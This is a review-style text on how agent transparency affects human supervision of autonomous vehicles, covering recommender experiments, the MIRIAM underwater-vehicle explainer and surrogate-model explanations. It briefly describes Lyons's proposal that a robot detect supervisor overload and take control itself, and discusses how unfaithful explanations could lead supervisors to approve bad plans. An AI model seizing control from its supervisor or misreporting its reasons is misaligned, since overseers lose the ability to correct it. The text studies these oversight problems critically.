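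*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) repeated the base-defence task but tested uncertainty as a separate addition to the display. Published summaries differ on the conditions. The article's abstract lists basic information, then reasons, then uncertainty, whereas Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues say the first display already included reasons, and that forecasts and then uncertainty were added. In both accounts, decisions improved with more information and workload did not rise significantly.

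This time the students were slower, which Stowers and colleagues attributed to the extra reading. The layout may also have contributed. The earlier experiment had shown some of the information through the vehicles on the map and in a pie chart, whereas the new display put most of it in a panel below the map. A few extra seconds may be acceptable in base defence, but not when the operator's time to veto an action is about to run out.

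### Convoy routes and an ambiguous reason

Showing more of an agent's reasoning can also make supervision worse. In two experiments that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. Some participants received only the suggestion. Others also received a reason, such as "dense fog ahead". A third group received the reason and the age of the information, as in "dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

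When participants knew little about the alternative route, the short reason made them less complacent and improved their choices. Adding the age of the report returned performance to about the level seen when no reason was given. The researchers suspect that participants found the age hard to interpret. An hour-old fog report, for example, might mean that the fog has cleared, or only that nobody has checked since.

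In the other experiment, participants had information about both routes, and RoboLeader's reasons no longer helped overall. The reasons seemed to harm the performance of people whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency. A reason is probably most useful when the supervisor lacks the facts to judge the proposal. If the facts are already on the screen, the supervisor can end up relying on the agent's reason instead of looking at them.

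The result complicates the naval-base example, where the age of the fog report was the most useful item on the display. The same fact can help or hurt supervisors, depending on whether they know what to do with it. A message such as "Fog report 50 minutes old: confirm before sending" would leave them less to interpret, but these experiments did not test one.

### The Australian studies

Australian researchers have measured hits and correct rejections separately in a series of uncrewed-vehicle experiments. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 undergraduates choose between two vehicles for each of 200 search missions. The right choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. The importance of each factor varied by mission, and conditions such as rain changed the factors' values.

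An agent called the Recommender suggested one of two vehicles, and participants had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other. The Recommender was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, the display showed only how heavily the Recommender had weighted each factor, which corresponds roughly to level 1. In the other half, the display also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor, how it had calculated the scores and which conditions it had taken into account.

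The fuller display showed the Recommender's mistakes. If the Recommender had failed to account for rain, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the chart of its calculations. The researchers had put harmless errors into 10% of the missions in which the advice was correct, so participants could not simply reject advice whenever they found an error.

The 64 participants who received no information about the Recommender's confidence had these average results:

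| Measure | Less information | More information |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted (hits) | 85% | 91% |
| Bad advice rejected (correct rejections) | 72% | 73% |
| Ability to tell good advice from bad (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Bias (c; more negative means readier to agree) | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time to a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload, on a scale of 1 to 10 | 4.56 | 4.31 |

Over 100 missions, 75 with good advice and 25 with bad, the fuller display led participants to accept about 68 good recommendations instead of 64. They rejected about 18 of the bad ones with either display, so about seven bad plans would have gone ahead. The one-point difference in rejections was not statistically significant.

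The improvement in d′ can look like better error detection, but the arithmetic shows where it came from. The formula is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. With the averages above, d′ is 1.04 + 0.58 = 1.62 for the simpler display and 1.34 + 0.61 = 1.95 for the fuller one. These values are lower than those in the table, presumably because the researchers scored each participant separately before averaging. Of the 0.33 increase, 0.30 comes from accepting more good advice and only 0.03 from rejecting more bad advice.

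The Recommender alone would have been right in 75% of missions. By the earlier formula, participants' supervision raised that to about 82% with the simpler display and 86.5% with the fuller one. During practice, the same group had chosen correctly 84% of the time without any advice. The comparison is rough because practice came first and lasted only 20 missions, but it suggests that the simpler display made people faster without making them more accurate.

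If participants kept fixing bad plans and overriding good ones at the same rates, those using the fuller display would spoil more good plans than they fixed bad ones once the agent was right more than 89% of the time. For the simpler display, the limit is 83%. Real supervisors would probably accept more plans from a better agent, which would raise both limits, and supervision could still be worthwhile above them because one bad plan may do far more harm than one needless override. Accepting good advice also has some value for supervision, although it does not test whether people catch errors.

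Participants had more to read but decided faster, so many may have used the Recommender's comparison as a shortcut. This could explain why rejections barely changed. The display put a green border around the vehicle that the Recommender preferred on each factor, and to find an error, a participant had to look beyond that border and notice that a symbol was missing.

Another 67 participants also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the labels were accurate. Tatasciore and colleagues found no overall benefit. Participants rejected 74% of bad advice when the Recommender was somewhat confident, but only 64% when it was highly confident. They were also more willing to accept good advice when confidence was high. The labels changed how willing people were to agree, but not how well they told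 good advice from bad.

In an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on in-flight icing, confidence information did make pilots less prone to automation bias. But the aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by always rejecting it. If that advice were right 60% of the time, always rejecting it would be wrong more often than right.

Other Australian experiments found similar results. According to a summary by Tatasciore and colleagues, a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues found that greater transparency led people to reject less of the bad advice. Two further studies, from 2023 and 2024, found that people became better at telling good advice from bad but also more inclined to agree. Gegoff and colleagues (2023) varied the agent's reliability and told participants how reliable it was. More transparency helped them reject bad advice from the less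 reliable agent, but not from the more reliable one. This limits the benefit for remote supervision, because an agent that is wrong a quarter of the time is unlikely to be deployed.

The American base-defence experiments did find more correct rejections, possibly because their fullest displays marked particular inputs as uncertain, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. A warning like this shows the supervisor what to check, whereas "somewhat confident" indicates only that something may be wrong. This explanation remains a guess because the two groups' tasks and displays differed in many other ways.

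### What the reviews found

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review of the early evidence by the Australian defence department's research arm, found that showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but that additional information sometimes made it worse. Workload and response time did not seem to change. Trust rose with uncertainty information in one experiment, but with reasoning and not uncertainty in another. Bhaskara counted only five studies, and Chen co-authored most of them, so they were hardly independent tests of the model.

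Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir started with 1,714 search results and ended with 17 experiments. They grouped these by what participants did:

- In six, participants responded to an agent's proposals. They generally judged the proposals more accurately with more transparency, and workload did not rise. Response times varied in both directions.
- In five, participants supervised an agent and could take over. Situation awareness, workload and performance tended to improve, though not in every experiment.
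- In six, participants only monitored an agent. The results showed no clear pattern, and almost none of these studies measured performance.

Only two of the 17 studies found that workload increased. This is evidence against the worry that explanations inevitably overload people. But the review could not combine the results into one estimate, because some papers reported few statistics. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and 12 of the studies used participants who were not experts in the task.

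van de Merwe and colleagues reported that transparency did not reduce decision accuracy in any of the studies. Their sample appears to include the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, which Tatasciore and colleagues cite for a fall in correct rejections. Both descriptions could be right, since people who agree more often with a mostly correct agent can become more accurate while catching fewer of its errors. A review that counts "accuracy" as one outcome would hide this.

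Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, along with the narrative reviews, as evidence that transparency can improve people's use of automation without slowing decisions or adding workload. Their own experiment fits that conclusion, but participants still accepted more than a quarter of the bad advice.

### Fitting the display to the supervisor's trust and workload

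Since extra information helps some people and hinders others, a display might adjust to the person using it. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggest varying how much of its reasoning an agent shows, depending on what the supervisor already knows and how prone they are to complacency. In their revised "dynamic" SAT model, the agent also receives information about the human's goals and reasoning. A supervisor could tell the base-defence agent to ignore a constraint that no longer applies, and the agent would then replan.

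An older proposal by Lyons, which Bhaskara describes, would have a robot monitor its supervisor for fatigue or overload. The robot could then recommend more autonomy for itself or, if safety required it, take control. This might keep a vehicle safe, but it would also weaken human oversight when several things were going wrong at once.

A milder step is to adapt only the display to the supervisor's workload. If five vehicles raised alerts at once, the screen could show the proposed actions and outcomes, and hold back the reasons until the supervisor asked for them. When little was happening, it could show everything. The computer would need to measure workload, for example from the number of unanswered messages, eye movements or physiological signals. It would also have to avoid making the job too easy. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (2026) describes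 an inverted U, in which performance suffers both when workload is very high and when it is so low that people become bored and inattentive.

Trust is harder to measure. A supervisor who accepts 95% of an agent's recommendations may trust it too much, or the agent may be right 95% of the time. Distinguishing the two requires identifying the wrong recommendations, which the computer can't do when it makes them. Training exercises with planted errors could show how often supervisors accept recommendations that are known to be wrong.

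It is also unclear how to adjust the display for a supervisor who trusts the agent too much. More explanation may not help, since it made people more willing to agree in the Australian experiments and seemed to hurt those most prone to complacency in the second RoboLeader experiment. Showing evidence against the plan, or the inputs the agent has not confirmed, might work better. The RoboLeader experiments support personalising displays, but they compared fixed displays and did not test one that changes during a mission. With a changing display, a supervisor who saw no warning could not be sure whether there was nothing to report or the computer had hidden the warning to save them effort.

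### Agents that recommend and wait

Most of the evidence on good and bad advice comes from experiments in which the agent waited for an answer, so by the do-nothing test the participants were in the loop. In the 2024 study, the researchers recorded a wrong answer when a participant didn't respond within the 25-second limit. If the participant had been on the loop, the recommended plan would have gone ahead.

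The experiments may overstate how many errors a supervisor on the loop would catch, because each mission presented a decision and participants knew that the advice was often wrong. A remote supervisor would first have to notice that something needed judging, perhaps after hours without a fault. The 2024 sessions lasted two hours, including training, and participants had no other task.

The laboratory explanations were also faithful, since the Recommender's chart showed its miscalculations. If an explanation is unfaithful, a supervisor could check it carefully and still approve a bad plan.

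Two studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review came closer to supervision on the loop. Participants watched uncrewed aircraft and took over to avoid hazards. Information about what the aircraft could do and where they were heading improved participants' situation awareness and lowered their workload.

Results with licensed nuclear operators were more mixed. Skraaning and Jamieson (2021), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that transparency helped when automation controlled individual components of a simulated plant. In a further experiment, an agent carried out the start-up procedure by itself while the operators monitored it and stepped in when it was interrupted. Separate screens showing the agent's current and past activities did not improve situation awareness, and operators detected fewer deviations in the plant with them than without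 them. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not watch both the agent and the plant, and that the screens drew their attention away from the plant.

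## MIRIAM: underwater vehicles that answer an operator's questions

Unlike the nuclear operators, who could check the agent's actions against the plant's own instruments, the supervisor of an underwater vehicle often has only a map on shore that updates when a message gets through. MIRIAM is a chat program that runs beside such a map and answers typed questions such as "Why is the vehicle spiralling up?" with possible reasons. Researchers at Heriot-Watt University developed it with SeeByte, an Edinburgh company. SeeByte's Neptune software lets the vehicles choose their own actions, and its SeeTrack software draws the map.

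In a small 2018 study, underwater-vehicle specialists found several brief reasons more helpful than longer or fewer ones. They were watching videos and had no decision to make, so the study does not show whether MIRIAM's explanations help people intervene at the right time.

### Why a healthy vehicle can look faulty

Seawater absorbs radio waves so strongly that WiFi fades out within a few centimetres, according to *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (2025). GPS signals don't reach a submerged vehicle either, so it has to estimate its position from its own movements, and the error grows with time. To correct the error, the vehicle interrupts its task and surfaces to get a GPS fix. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2022) points out that an experienced operator could think of several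 reasons for such a change of behaviour, while a novice might not think of any.

Survey vehicles shaped like torpedoes can steer only while moving forwards, so they often climb in a spiral. The operator sees the vehicle circling when it should be heading to its next survey area. A jammed rudder would look much the same. If something is wrong, letting the vehicle continue risks losing it, but aborting wastes the mission if the vehicle is working normally. These may be the only two options. In the research fleet that the 2025 paper describes, an abort was the only command the operator could send by sound, though the developers planned to add others, such as surfacing and loitering.

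Getting more information from the vehicle takes time. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial with modems that had a range of 3,500 metres and sent at most 13,900 bits a second. At that rate, the 100-kilobyte photograph in the earlier example would take about a minute to send instead of thirteen. Sound takes more than two seconds to travel 3,500 metres, so a question to the vehicle and its reply would take nearly five. These are best cases, because underwater links often drop out.

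Vehicles working together also have to take turns sending messages. In the 2025 fleet, a lead vehicle requests a status report from each of the others, one at a time, so that their messages do not collide. If each exchange took five seconds, a supervisor with six vehicles would get an update on each one only every 30 seconds.

*Compressed Underwater Acoustic Communications for Dynamic Interaction with Underwater Vehicles* (2019) describes a protocol that saves capacity by having the vehicle and the control centre send nothing while the measured data match a prediction. Most messages are therefore about unexpected events, which are the ones a supervisor most needs explained. However, silence can mean either that the vehicle is following its plan or that it has lost its link.

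The link to the vehicle has little bandwidth, so MIRIAM composes its explanations ashore, on the supervisor's computer, from the status the vehicle sends. A long explanation therefore uses no more bandwidth than a short one. However, a model infers the explanation from that status, so it may differ from what happened on board.

### From an expert's commentary to an answer

The researchers built this model with what they call the speak-aloud method, in which an expert watched recorded missions in SeeTrack and explained why the vehicle was behaving as it did. The researchers turned this commentary into a decision tree, a branching diagram that leads from a behaviour, such as spiralling up, to its possible reasons. The reasons become more specific further down the tree, from getting a GPS fix, for example, to getting one at the start of a survey to improve data quality.

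During a mission, MIRIAM also keeps a database of events, which draws on the mission plan, the vehicle's status and reports from an earlier program that summarised missions (Hastie, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, *MIRIAM*, 2017). MIRIAM uses the database to answer factual questions, such as when a vehicle will reach a given point, and to warn the operator, unprompted, about faults or a low battery. It pins critical warnings to the screen so that they don't scroll away.

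When the supervisor types a question, the program uses hand-written rules to identify its topic. Someone who asks "Where is Survey0?" can follow up with "What about Survey1?" and the program fills in the missing words. For a "why" question, the program checks the tree against the mission's current status and history, picks out the reasons that could apply and gives each a confidence value. Confidence above 80% counts as high, 40% to 80% as medium and anything lower as low. The researchers set these limits with the expert.

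*Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) gives no formula for the percentages and does not report how often high-confidence answers were right. Without that record, a supervisor cannot tell how much to trust an answer labelled "high confidence".

MIRIAM turns the result into words using templates, which are standard sentences with blanks. The researchers preferred templates to more flexible language generation because customers such as the military and energy companies wanted consistent wording. In *Explain Yourself*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) mention informal feedback that phrases like "it is likely" might make users less confident in the system, and they take this as a reason to avoid such phrases in high-risk work. But a supervisor should be less confident when the evidence for an answer is weak.

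The speak-aloud method works with any control software, because the expert describes only what the vehicle does. The researchers suggest it could also describe vehicles that run on complex deep-learning models. They expect operators to understand the explanations, since the expert comes from the same profession. Neither advantage ensures that an explanation is faithful to how the software made its decision. An expert who knows Neptune's rules will probably give the true reason for a manoeuvre. But nobody can read a neural network's workings directly, so the same expert might give a reason that operators find convincing even though it had nothing to do with the decision.

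### Why is the vehicle spiralling up?

In an example from Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, the supervisor asks why the vehicle is spiralling up. MIRIAM gives two possible reasons, both with medium confidence. The vehicle may be getting a GPS fix at the start of an area called Survey0, to improve the data, or it may be moving to its safe depth of five metres. When the supervisor asks again, after a status message that the vehicle has reached Survey0, MIRIAM gives only the GPS fix, now with high confidence.

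Bayes' rule shows how one short message could have this effect. The numbers here are invented, and MIRIAM may calculate its confidence differently. Suppose the two reasons start out equally likely, at 50% each. Suppose also that a vehicle climbing for a fix would report its arrival at Survey0 during the climb in 90% of cases, and a vehicle changing depth for a transit in only 10%. After the message, the probability of a GPS fix is

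(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

which is above the 80% limit for high confidence. The vehicle did not have to send an explanation, only the fact that it had arrived.

The earlier, uncertain answer may already have been enough for the supervisor. Both reasons are harmless, so the supervisor can wait for more data without aborting the mission. This works only if the list includes every plausible reason. If the expert never saw a vehicle spiral because of a jammed rudder, the tree has no branch for it, and MIRIAM would give two harmless reasons for a real fault. Unless the vehicle had detected the problem and issued a fault warning, the explanation would make the supervisor less likely to investigate.

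Follow-up questions can show which part of an explanation is uncertain. In a fuller version of the dialogue in *Explain Yourself*, the supervisor then asks why the vehicle is getting a GPS fix. MIRIAM gives the start of the survey as the reason, but with medium confidence, which is lower than its confidence that the vehicle is getting a fix.

MIRIAM also answers "why not" questions. A supervisor who notices that a vehicle has gone a long time without a fix can ask why it isn't getting one. In the printed example, the answer is that the vehicle is not allowed to get a fix during its transit to the next point. Knowing this rule will help the supervisor the next time the vehicle stays down longer than expected.

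### How many reasons, and how much detail

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues wanted to know how much of the tree to show. They borrowed two terms from a 2013 study of song recommendations by Kulesza and colleagues. They use "soundness" for the amount of detail in each reason and "completeness" for the number of possible reasons given. "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix" has low soundness, and adding where and why raises it. The short version is as true as the long one, so "soundness" here doesn't have its ordinary meaning of correctness.

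They compared three styles:

- several detailed reasons (high soundness, high completeness)
- one detailed reason (high soundness, low completeness), which was the one with the highest confidence
- several brief reasons (low soundness, high completeness)

They left out a single brief reason because they thought it would omit too much to be useful.

The 21 participants all worked on software for underwater vehicles, as operators, developers or engineers. Seven saw each style. Everyone watched the same three videos of simulated missions, which showed a map beside a chat where an operator asked MIRIAM questions. After each video, they rated statements from 1 to 7, including whether the explanations had increased their understanding of how the vehicles work and what the vehicles were doing. They rated their trust once, at the end.

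| Average rating | Several brief reasons | Several detailed reasons | One detailed reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, overall (out of 7) | 5.86 | 5.31 | 5.00 |
| How the vehicles work | 5.57 | 5.05 | 4.81 |
| What they were doing | 6.14 | 5.57 | 5.19 |
| Worth reading | 6.24 | 5.76 | 5.62 |
| Trust | 72% | 77% | 68% |

Explanations that gave several brief reasons scored significantly higher than either of the other styles on all three measures of understanding. The styles did not differ significantly in trust or in whether the explanations were worth reading, so the higher trust with full detail may be due to chance.

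Showing only the most likely reason caused a problem in one video, where that reason changed between MIRIAM's two answers. Participants shown a single reason saw it replaced by another, while those given the full list had seen the new reason from the start. The researchers suggest this may also explain the lower trust in the single-reason group.

Kulesza and colleagues found that full detail worked best for song recommendations. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues think their own result differed because their participants were specialists, for whom the detail was redundant. Helen Hastie, a co-author, told the trade magazine Offshore Technology that long explanations can feel like a waste of time to experts, while inexperienced operators may find short ones too unclear to base a decision on. That is plausible, but the 2018 study had no inexperienced participants.

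The ratings are weak evidence of understanding. The researchers did not test whether participants could say what the vehicle was doing or predict what it would do next. Before watching the videos, participants had rated their knowledge of underwater vehicles above 6 out of 7 on average. A specialist who already knew why the vehicle was spiralling could truthfully say that the explanation added nothing. Participants could also sincerely rate an explanation as helpful even if it had misled them. Every group received explanations, so the study compares styles of explanation and cannot show that any of them is better than none. In *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie, 2020), the researchers themselves wrote that the explanations had "marginally improved" operators' understanding.

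The sample was also smaller than the statistics suggest. The researchers pooled the ratings from all three videos, which gave 21 for each style, but these came from only seven people. Someone who rates generously after one video will probably do so after the next. If ρ is the correlation between one person's ratings, 21 ratings are worth about

21 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, that is between 10 and 11. Two generous raters could have produced the main result. If two of the seven people who saw brief reasons habitually scored everything two points higher than their colleagues, they would raise the group's average by 0.57, slightly more than its lead of 0.55 over several detailed reasons.

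The ranking may also change with practice. Participants who saw one detailed reason gave higher ratings for how the vehicles work as the videos went on, and by the last video their ratings were the highest of any group. Three videos are too few to tell what a supervisor would prefer after months of missions.

### Questions during a simulated mission

*Keep Me in the Loop* used a more objective measure. Robb and colleagues had 16 SeeByte employees watch a simulated mission at eight times normal speed, with SeeTrack on one side of the screen and MIRIAM on the other. Using a version of the freeze technique, an experimenter asked eight questions, such as how much of the mission was complete and whether the battery would last until the recovery point. On average, participants answered 85% of the questions correctly.

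The participants also said where they had found each answer. On average, they used chat for 6.3 of the eight answers and SeeTrack for 3.9 (answers that drew on both count towards each figure). This surprised the researchers, because the participants had helped to develop the original interface. Those who relied more on chat also gave more correct answers, with a correlation of 0.72 after the researchers controlled for how strongly each person preferred to think in diagrams.

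Robb and colleagues conclude that adding chat can improve situation awareness over graphics alone, but their study does not establish this because nobody used graphics alone. They chose an observational design with no separate conditions because they could recruit so few experts. More attentive people may have both used the chat more and answered better. MIRIAM could also answer some of the questions directly, so the scores partly reflect how easily people could look up the answers.

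The version of MIRIAM that participants used could report what the vehicle was doing but could not explain its behaviour. One participant complained that it could not clarify what a "general electric fault" was. Another noticed that it had left out the spiral down to survey depth. The researchers added explanations of behaviour later, so the study provides evidence about status updates in a chat window but little evidence about the value of explaining behaviour.

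MIRIAM responded appropriately to 86% of questions that were correctly spelled and within its subject, but to only 79% of everything people typed. This is a practical limit of typed questions, because a supervisor worried about a spiralling vehicle may not have time to rephrase one.

### A real vehicle in a Scottish loch

The 2018 trial was MIRIAM's first test with a real vehicle. A team in a boat launched a two-metre survey vehicle into a sea loch, while the operator sat in a control room ashore. The control room had no acoustic modem, so a small uncrewed surface craft relayed the vehicle's acoustic messages by WiFi. After six days of trials over about six weeks, the operator could follow a seabed survey on the map and ask MIRIAM about its progress. The operator could not act through the chat and still had to use SeeTrack to start or abort the mission.

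The trial exposed an assumption that had gone unnoticed in simulation, where vehicles were always available over WiFi. MIRIAM's code for finding vehicles therefore could not cope with an intermittent acoustic link. The real vehicle also formatted its messages differently from the simulated one. Its plan and objectives came through correctly, but the mismatch affected its GPS position. Any explanation that depends on the vehicle's position would repeat such an error, with no sign of it in the wording.

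Offshore Technology reported that the loch trial had increased situational awareness and trust. The paper on the trial describes a working connection and the faults the team found, but includes no measurements of situational awareness or trust. The magazine also reported plans to use MIRIAM with a tracked inspection robot at the energy company Total's gas plant in Shetland, where staff would be able to give commands as well as ask questions.

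### When the mission fails

A supervisor most needs an explanation when the robot has stopped and someone has to decide what to do. In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023) tested explanations of failed missions on members of the public, using videos of a simulated inspection robot on land, and analysed 238 sets of responses. Each participant watched two successful missions and five failures. After each video, they chose what had happened from a list and rated their confidence, then read the robot's explanation and answered both questions again.

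The researchers wrote five kinds of explanation by hand. For a robot that had run low on power, they were:

- the goal only, which added no new information and served as the control
- the action: the robot could not continue on its planned path
- the action and its cause: it could not continue because it had been working hard and was low on power
- the history: it set out, slowed to a stop and could not continue
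- the history and the cause together

Participants identified the failure more accurately after reading either of the explanations that gave a cause. The other explanations did not improve accuracy, but the history without a cause still made people significantly more confident in their understanding of the failure than the control did.

This result strengthens the doubts about the 2018 ratings, since it shows that people can feel they understand more when they don't. It also suggests a risk in supervising from status messages alone. Messages such as "Reached Survey0", "spiralling up" and "stopped" report what the vehicle did but not why, so a supervisor who has followed every message may still feel they understand the situation better than they do.

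Trust was highest when the explanation gave both the history and the cause. Robb and colleagues think explanations can help rebuild trust after an error. Whether an explanation should rebuild trust depends on the error. Someone who learns that a flat battery stopped the robot has good reason to keep trusting its navigation, but less reason to trust it to finish a long inspection.

The participants were not trained operators, and the researchers note that experts might prefer shorter explanations. The explanations were also always true, and the robot did not have to communicate over an acoustic link. Even so, the findings suggest that an underwater vehicle that can send very little should send a battery level or a fault code first, since either takes only a few bytes and may identify the cause. A record of the vehicle's movements takes many more bytes and, on its own, could leave the supervisor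 confident in a wrong conclusion.

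## Explaining survey vessels with learned models of their behaviour

MIRIAM's reasons came from a tree that researchers drew up by hand from an expert's commentary. Companies such as SeeByte keep adding behaviours and internal states to their vehicles' software for new customers, so someone has to keep revising such a tree. Until they do, its explanations may describe an older version of the software. Konstantinos Gavriilidis, a doctoral student at Heriot-Watt, worked with SeeByte on a way to learn the tree from the vehicle's records. The learned tree is a surrogate model, a simpler model that predicts an agent's behaviour and is used to explain it.

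Engineers can build a surrogate without access to the vendor's code, using records of the situations a vehicle met and what it did in each. When the software changes, they can collect new records and retrain the surrogate. Gavriilidis and colleagues outlined this idea in 2022, describing a layer that could sit on top of any vendor's software and run ashore, using whatever data the vehicles send. One explainer could then serve a mixed fleet.

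The surrogate predicted the behaviour of survey vessels well, but that is weak evidence that the reasons it gives are the true ones.

### From five logged states to a sentence

For the 2023 version, Gavriilidis and colleagues first interviewed a SeeByte expert about how the software chooses a behaviour. This helped them decide what to log, so the method still needed some inside knowledge. They recorded five states:

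- whether the vessel has a plan ready
- its current objective
- the type of progress it is making
- whether the objective is the same as before
- whether it has found an obstacle

The surrogate had to predict which of six behaviours was active: waiting, transit, surveying, holding position, transit on a replanned route, or avoiding an obstacle. Ten simulated missions, averaging 22.5 minutes, produced 5,056 records, or about one every 2.7 seconds.

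The researchers compared five kinds of model. A decision tree predicted the vessels' behaviour correctly 89.8% of the time, and a small neural network 89.9%. They chose the tree because people can read it. It had at most 15 endpoints, and the tests leading to each one, such as "obstacle found?", explain the prediction.

The program stores each prediction as an entry with the vessel, the behaviour, its cause and the time. A grammar program then turns the entry into a sentence, for example that a vessel in transit has changed its route to avoid an obstacle. The framework also covers "what if?" questions, which a surrogate can answer by changing one of the five states and predicting again. The answer is a guess if the new combination never occurred in the ten missions.

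### Shapley values

Future vendor software might be too complicated for a small decision tree to imitate, and people can't read the reasons for a prediction from a neural network as they can from a tree. Gavriilidis and colleagues therefore also calculated Shapley values as a proof of concept. These values divide the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs, or features.

The calculation starts from the model's average prediction and reveals the features one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when its value becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed. With two features, A and B, there are only two orders, so the value of A is

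½ × [v(A) − v(nothing)] + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)],

where v is the model's average prediction when it knows only what is in the brackets.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surrogate gives "avoid obstacle" an average probability of 20%. Knowing only that the vessel has found an obstacle raises this to 60%, knowing only that it is in transit raises it to 30%, and knowing both raises it to 90%. Then

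obstacle: ½ × (60 − 20) + ½ × (90 − 30) = 50 points

transit: ½ × (30 − 20) + ½ × (90 − 60) = 20 points.

The two values add up to 70 points, the whole rise from 20% to 90%. An explanation with room for only one reason should give the obstacle.

Shapley values and the path through the tree can suggest different reasons for the same prediction. In one published example, where a vessel was moving to its launch point, the tree's path used three states, but the Shapley values attributed the prediction mostly to the current objective. Both explanations can describe the surrogate correctly, because a test on the path adds little to the Shapley values if most records pass it anyway. They do not describe the vendor's software, which is not used in the calculation.

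### Accuracy in simulation and on the river

The tree and the neural network scored almost the same, so a more powerful model would probably not have helped. The five states more likely limited the scores. If a vessel sometimes surveys and sometimes holds position while all five have the same values, no model can use them to predict which it is doing. Gavriilidis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the errors, and suspect that their logs lacked one of the software's internal states. For example, the surrogate did not capture some cases in which the vessel had found an obstacle and replanned but could still carry on with its objective.

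The tree also seems to have done worse on rarer behaviours. It recognised, on average, 85% of the cases of each behaviour, which is lower than its overall accuracy. A supervisor is more likely to ask about a rare behaviour than a common one.

The researchers then tested the surrogate on the Charles River in Boston with two uncrewed surface vessels, Heron and Philos. Heron carried out the plan while Philos looked for obstacles and reported them to Heron. The surrogate was right for 99% of 1,331 records, and it was wrong only when it confused surveying with transit. For practical reasons, the vessels never had to hold position, a behaviour that the surrogate had confused with others in simulation, so the result does not show that real missions are easier to explain than simulated ones.

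Both percentages are calculated over all records, but a supervisor usually asks for an explanation when the behaviour changes. Suppose a mission produces 500 records and includes ten changes of behaviour. A surrogate that was wrong only in the first record after each change would be 98% accurate, but it would give a false explanation all ten times the supervisor was most likely to want one. The errors on the river may have followed this pattern, because the researchers think the logged progress type did not fully mark the switch between transit and survey.

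*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) reports a similar problem with surrogates fitted around a single case. Most test points lay some distance from the case, where the surrogate agreed better with the original model, so the average understated its errors near the decision that needed explaining.

### Tracing a false explanation

Gavriilidis and colleagues show explanations from four moments in one mission, and the third is false. The vessel had already started its survey, but the logged progress type still had a value that fitted another behaviour, apparently transit. The tree applied its rules correctly to this value and predicted the wrong behaviour. The Shapley calculation then divided the credit for that prediction among the inputs, and the grammar program turned the result into a normal sentence with nothing in it to warn a supervisor of the error.

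The Shapley values would also have misled an engineer looking for the fault. They assigned all the credit to the current objective, but the researchers traced the error to the progress type.

A supervisor with an up-to-date map might notice the vessel running survey lines and ignore the explanation. An underwater vehicle's last known position could be several minutes old, so the supervisor might not notice the mismatch. When the vehicle reports its active behaviour, software ashore could compare that report with the surrogate's prediction and withhold the explanation if they differ. This check would have caught this error, but it can't detect a wrong reason given for the right behaviour.

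### Why accurate predictions can come with false reasons

Suppose a vendor's software sends a vessel home when its battery falls to 20%. In every logged mission, the vessel starts fully charged and reaches 20% after an hour. If the logs include elapsed time but not battery level, the surrogate will learn that the vessel goes home after an hour. It will predict every logged return correctly, and the Shapley values will attribute these predictions entirely to elapsed time. But the explanation "returning because an hour has passed" is false. On a day with strong currents, the battery might fall to 20% in 40 minutes, and the vessel would turn back 20 minutes earlier than the surrogate predicted.

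The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the general case against such explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She points out that a surrogate that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong a tenth of the time, and that even a near-perfect one may use different features. Her example is software that predicts whether a prisoner will be arrested again after release. The software might use only age and criminal history, but both are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could predict its output fairly well from race. Someone who took the surrogate as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the software used race.

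Rudin recommends using models that people can read. This is a serious objection to using surrogates for survey vessels, because the behaviour choices that surrogates imitate are deterministic. In principle, the vendor's software could log the condition that triggered each choice, so nobody would need to infer it. The practical argument for surrogates is that every vendor would have to agree to provide and update such a log.

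Other researchers defend prediction as a test of faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns language models that explain their own answers, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar but altered cases. This test would also reject the explanation in the battery example if one of the altered cases had a half-charged battery. But ordinary mission logs may contain no such case, because the battery drains as time passes.

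The river trial tested the surrogate on new missions, but it did not vary one possible cause at a time. Researchers could do this in a simulator, without access to the vendor's code. They could change the battery level alone, then the time alone, and check whether the vessel and the surrogate respond in the same way.

Even these tests could not cover every situation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes agreement on a finite set of cases from agreement on every possible input. Researchers can convert some models made of many decision trees into a single equivalent tree, but they need the original model. Even checking whether a given tree is equivalent is computationally hard in general. With closed software, outsiders can only show that the surrogate agreed with it in the cases they tested.

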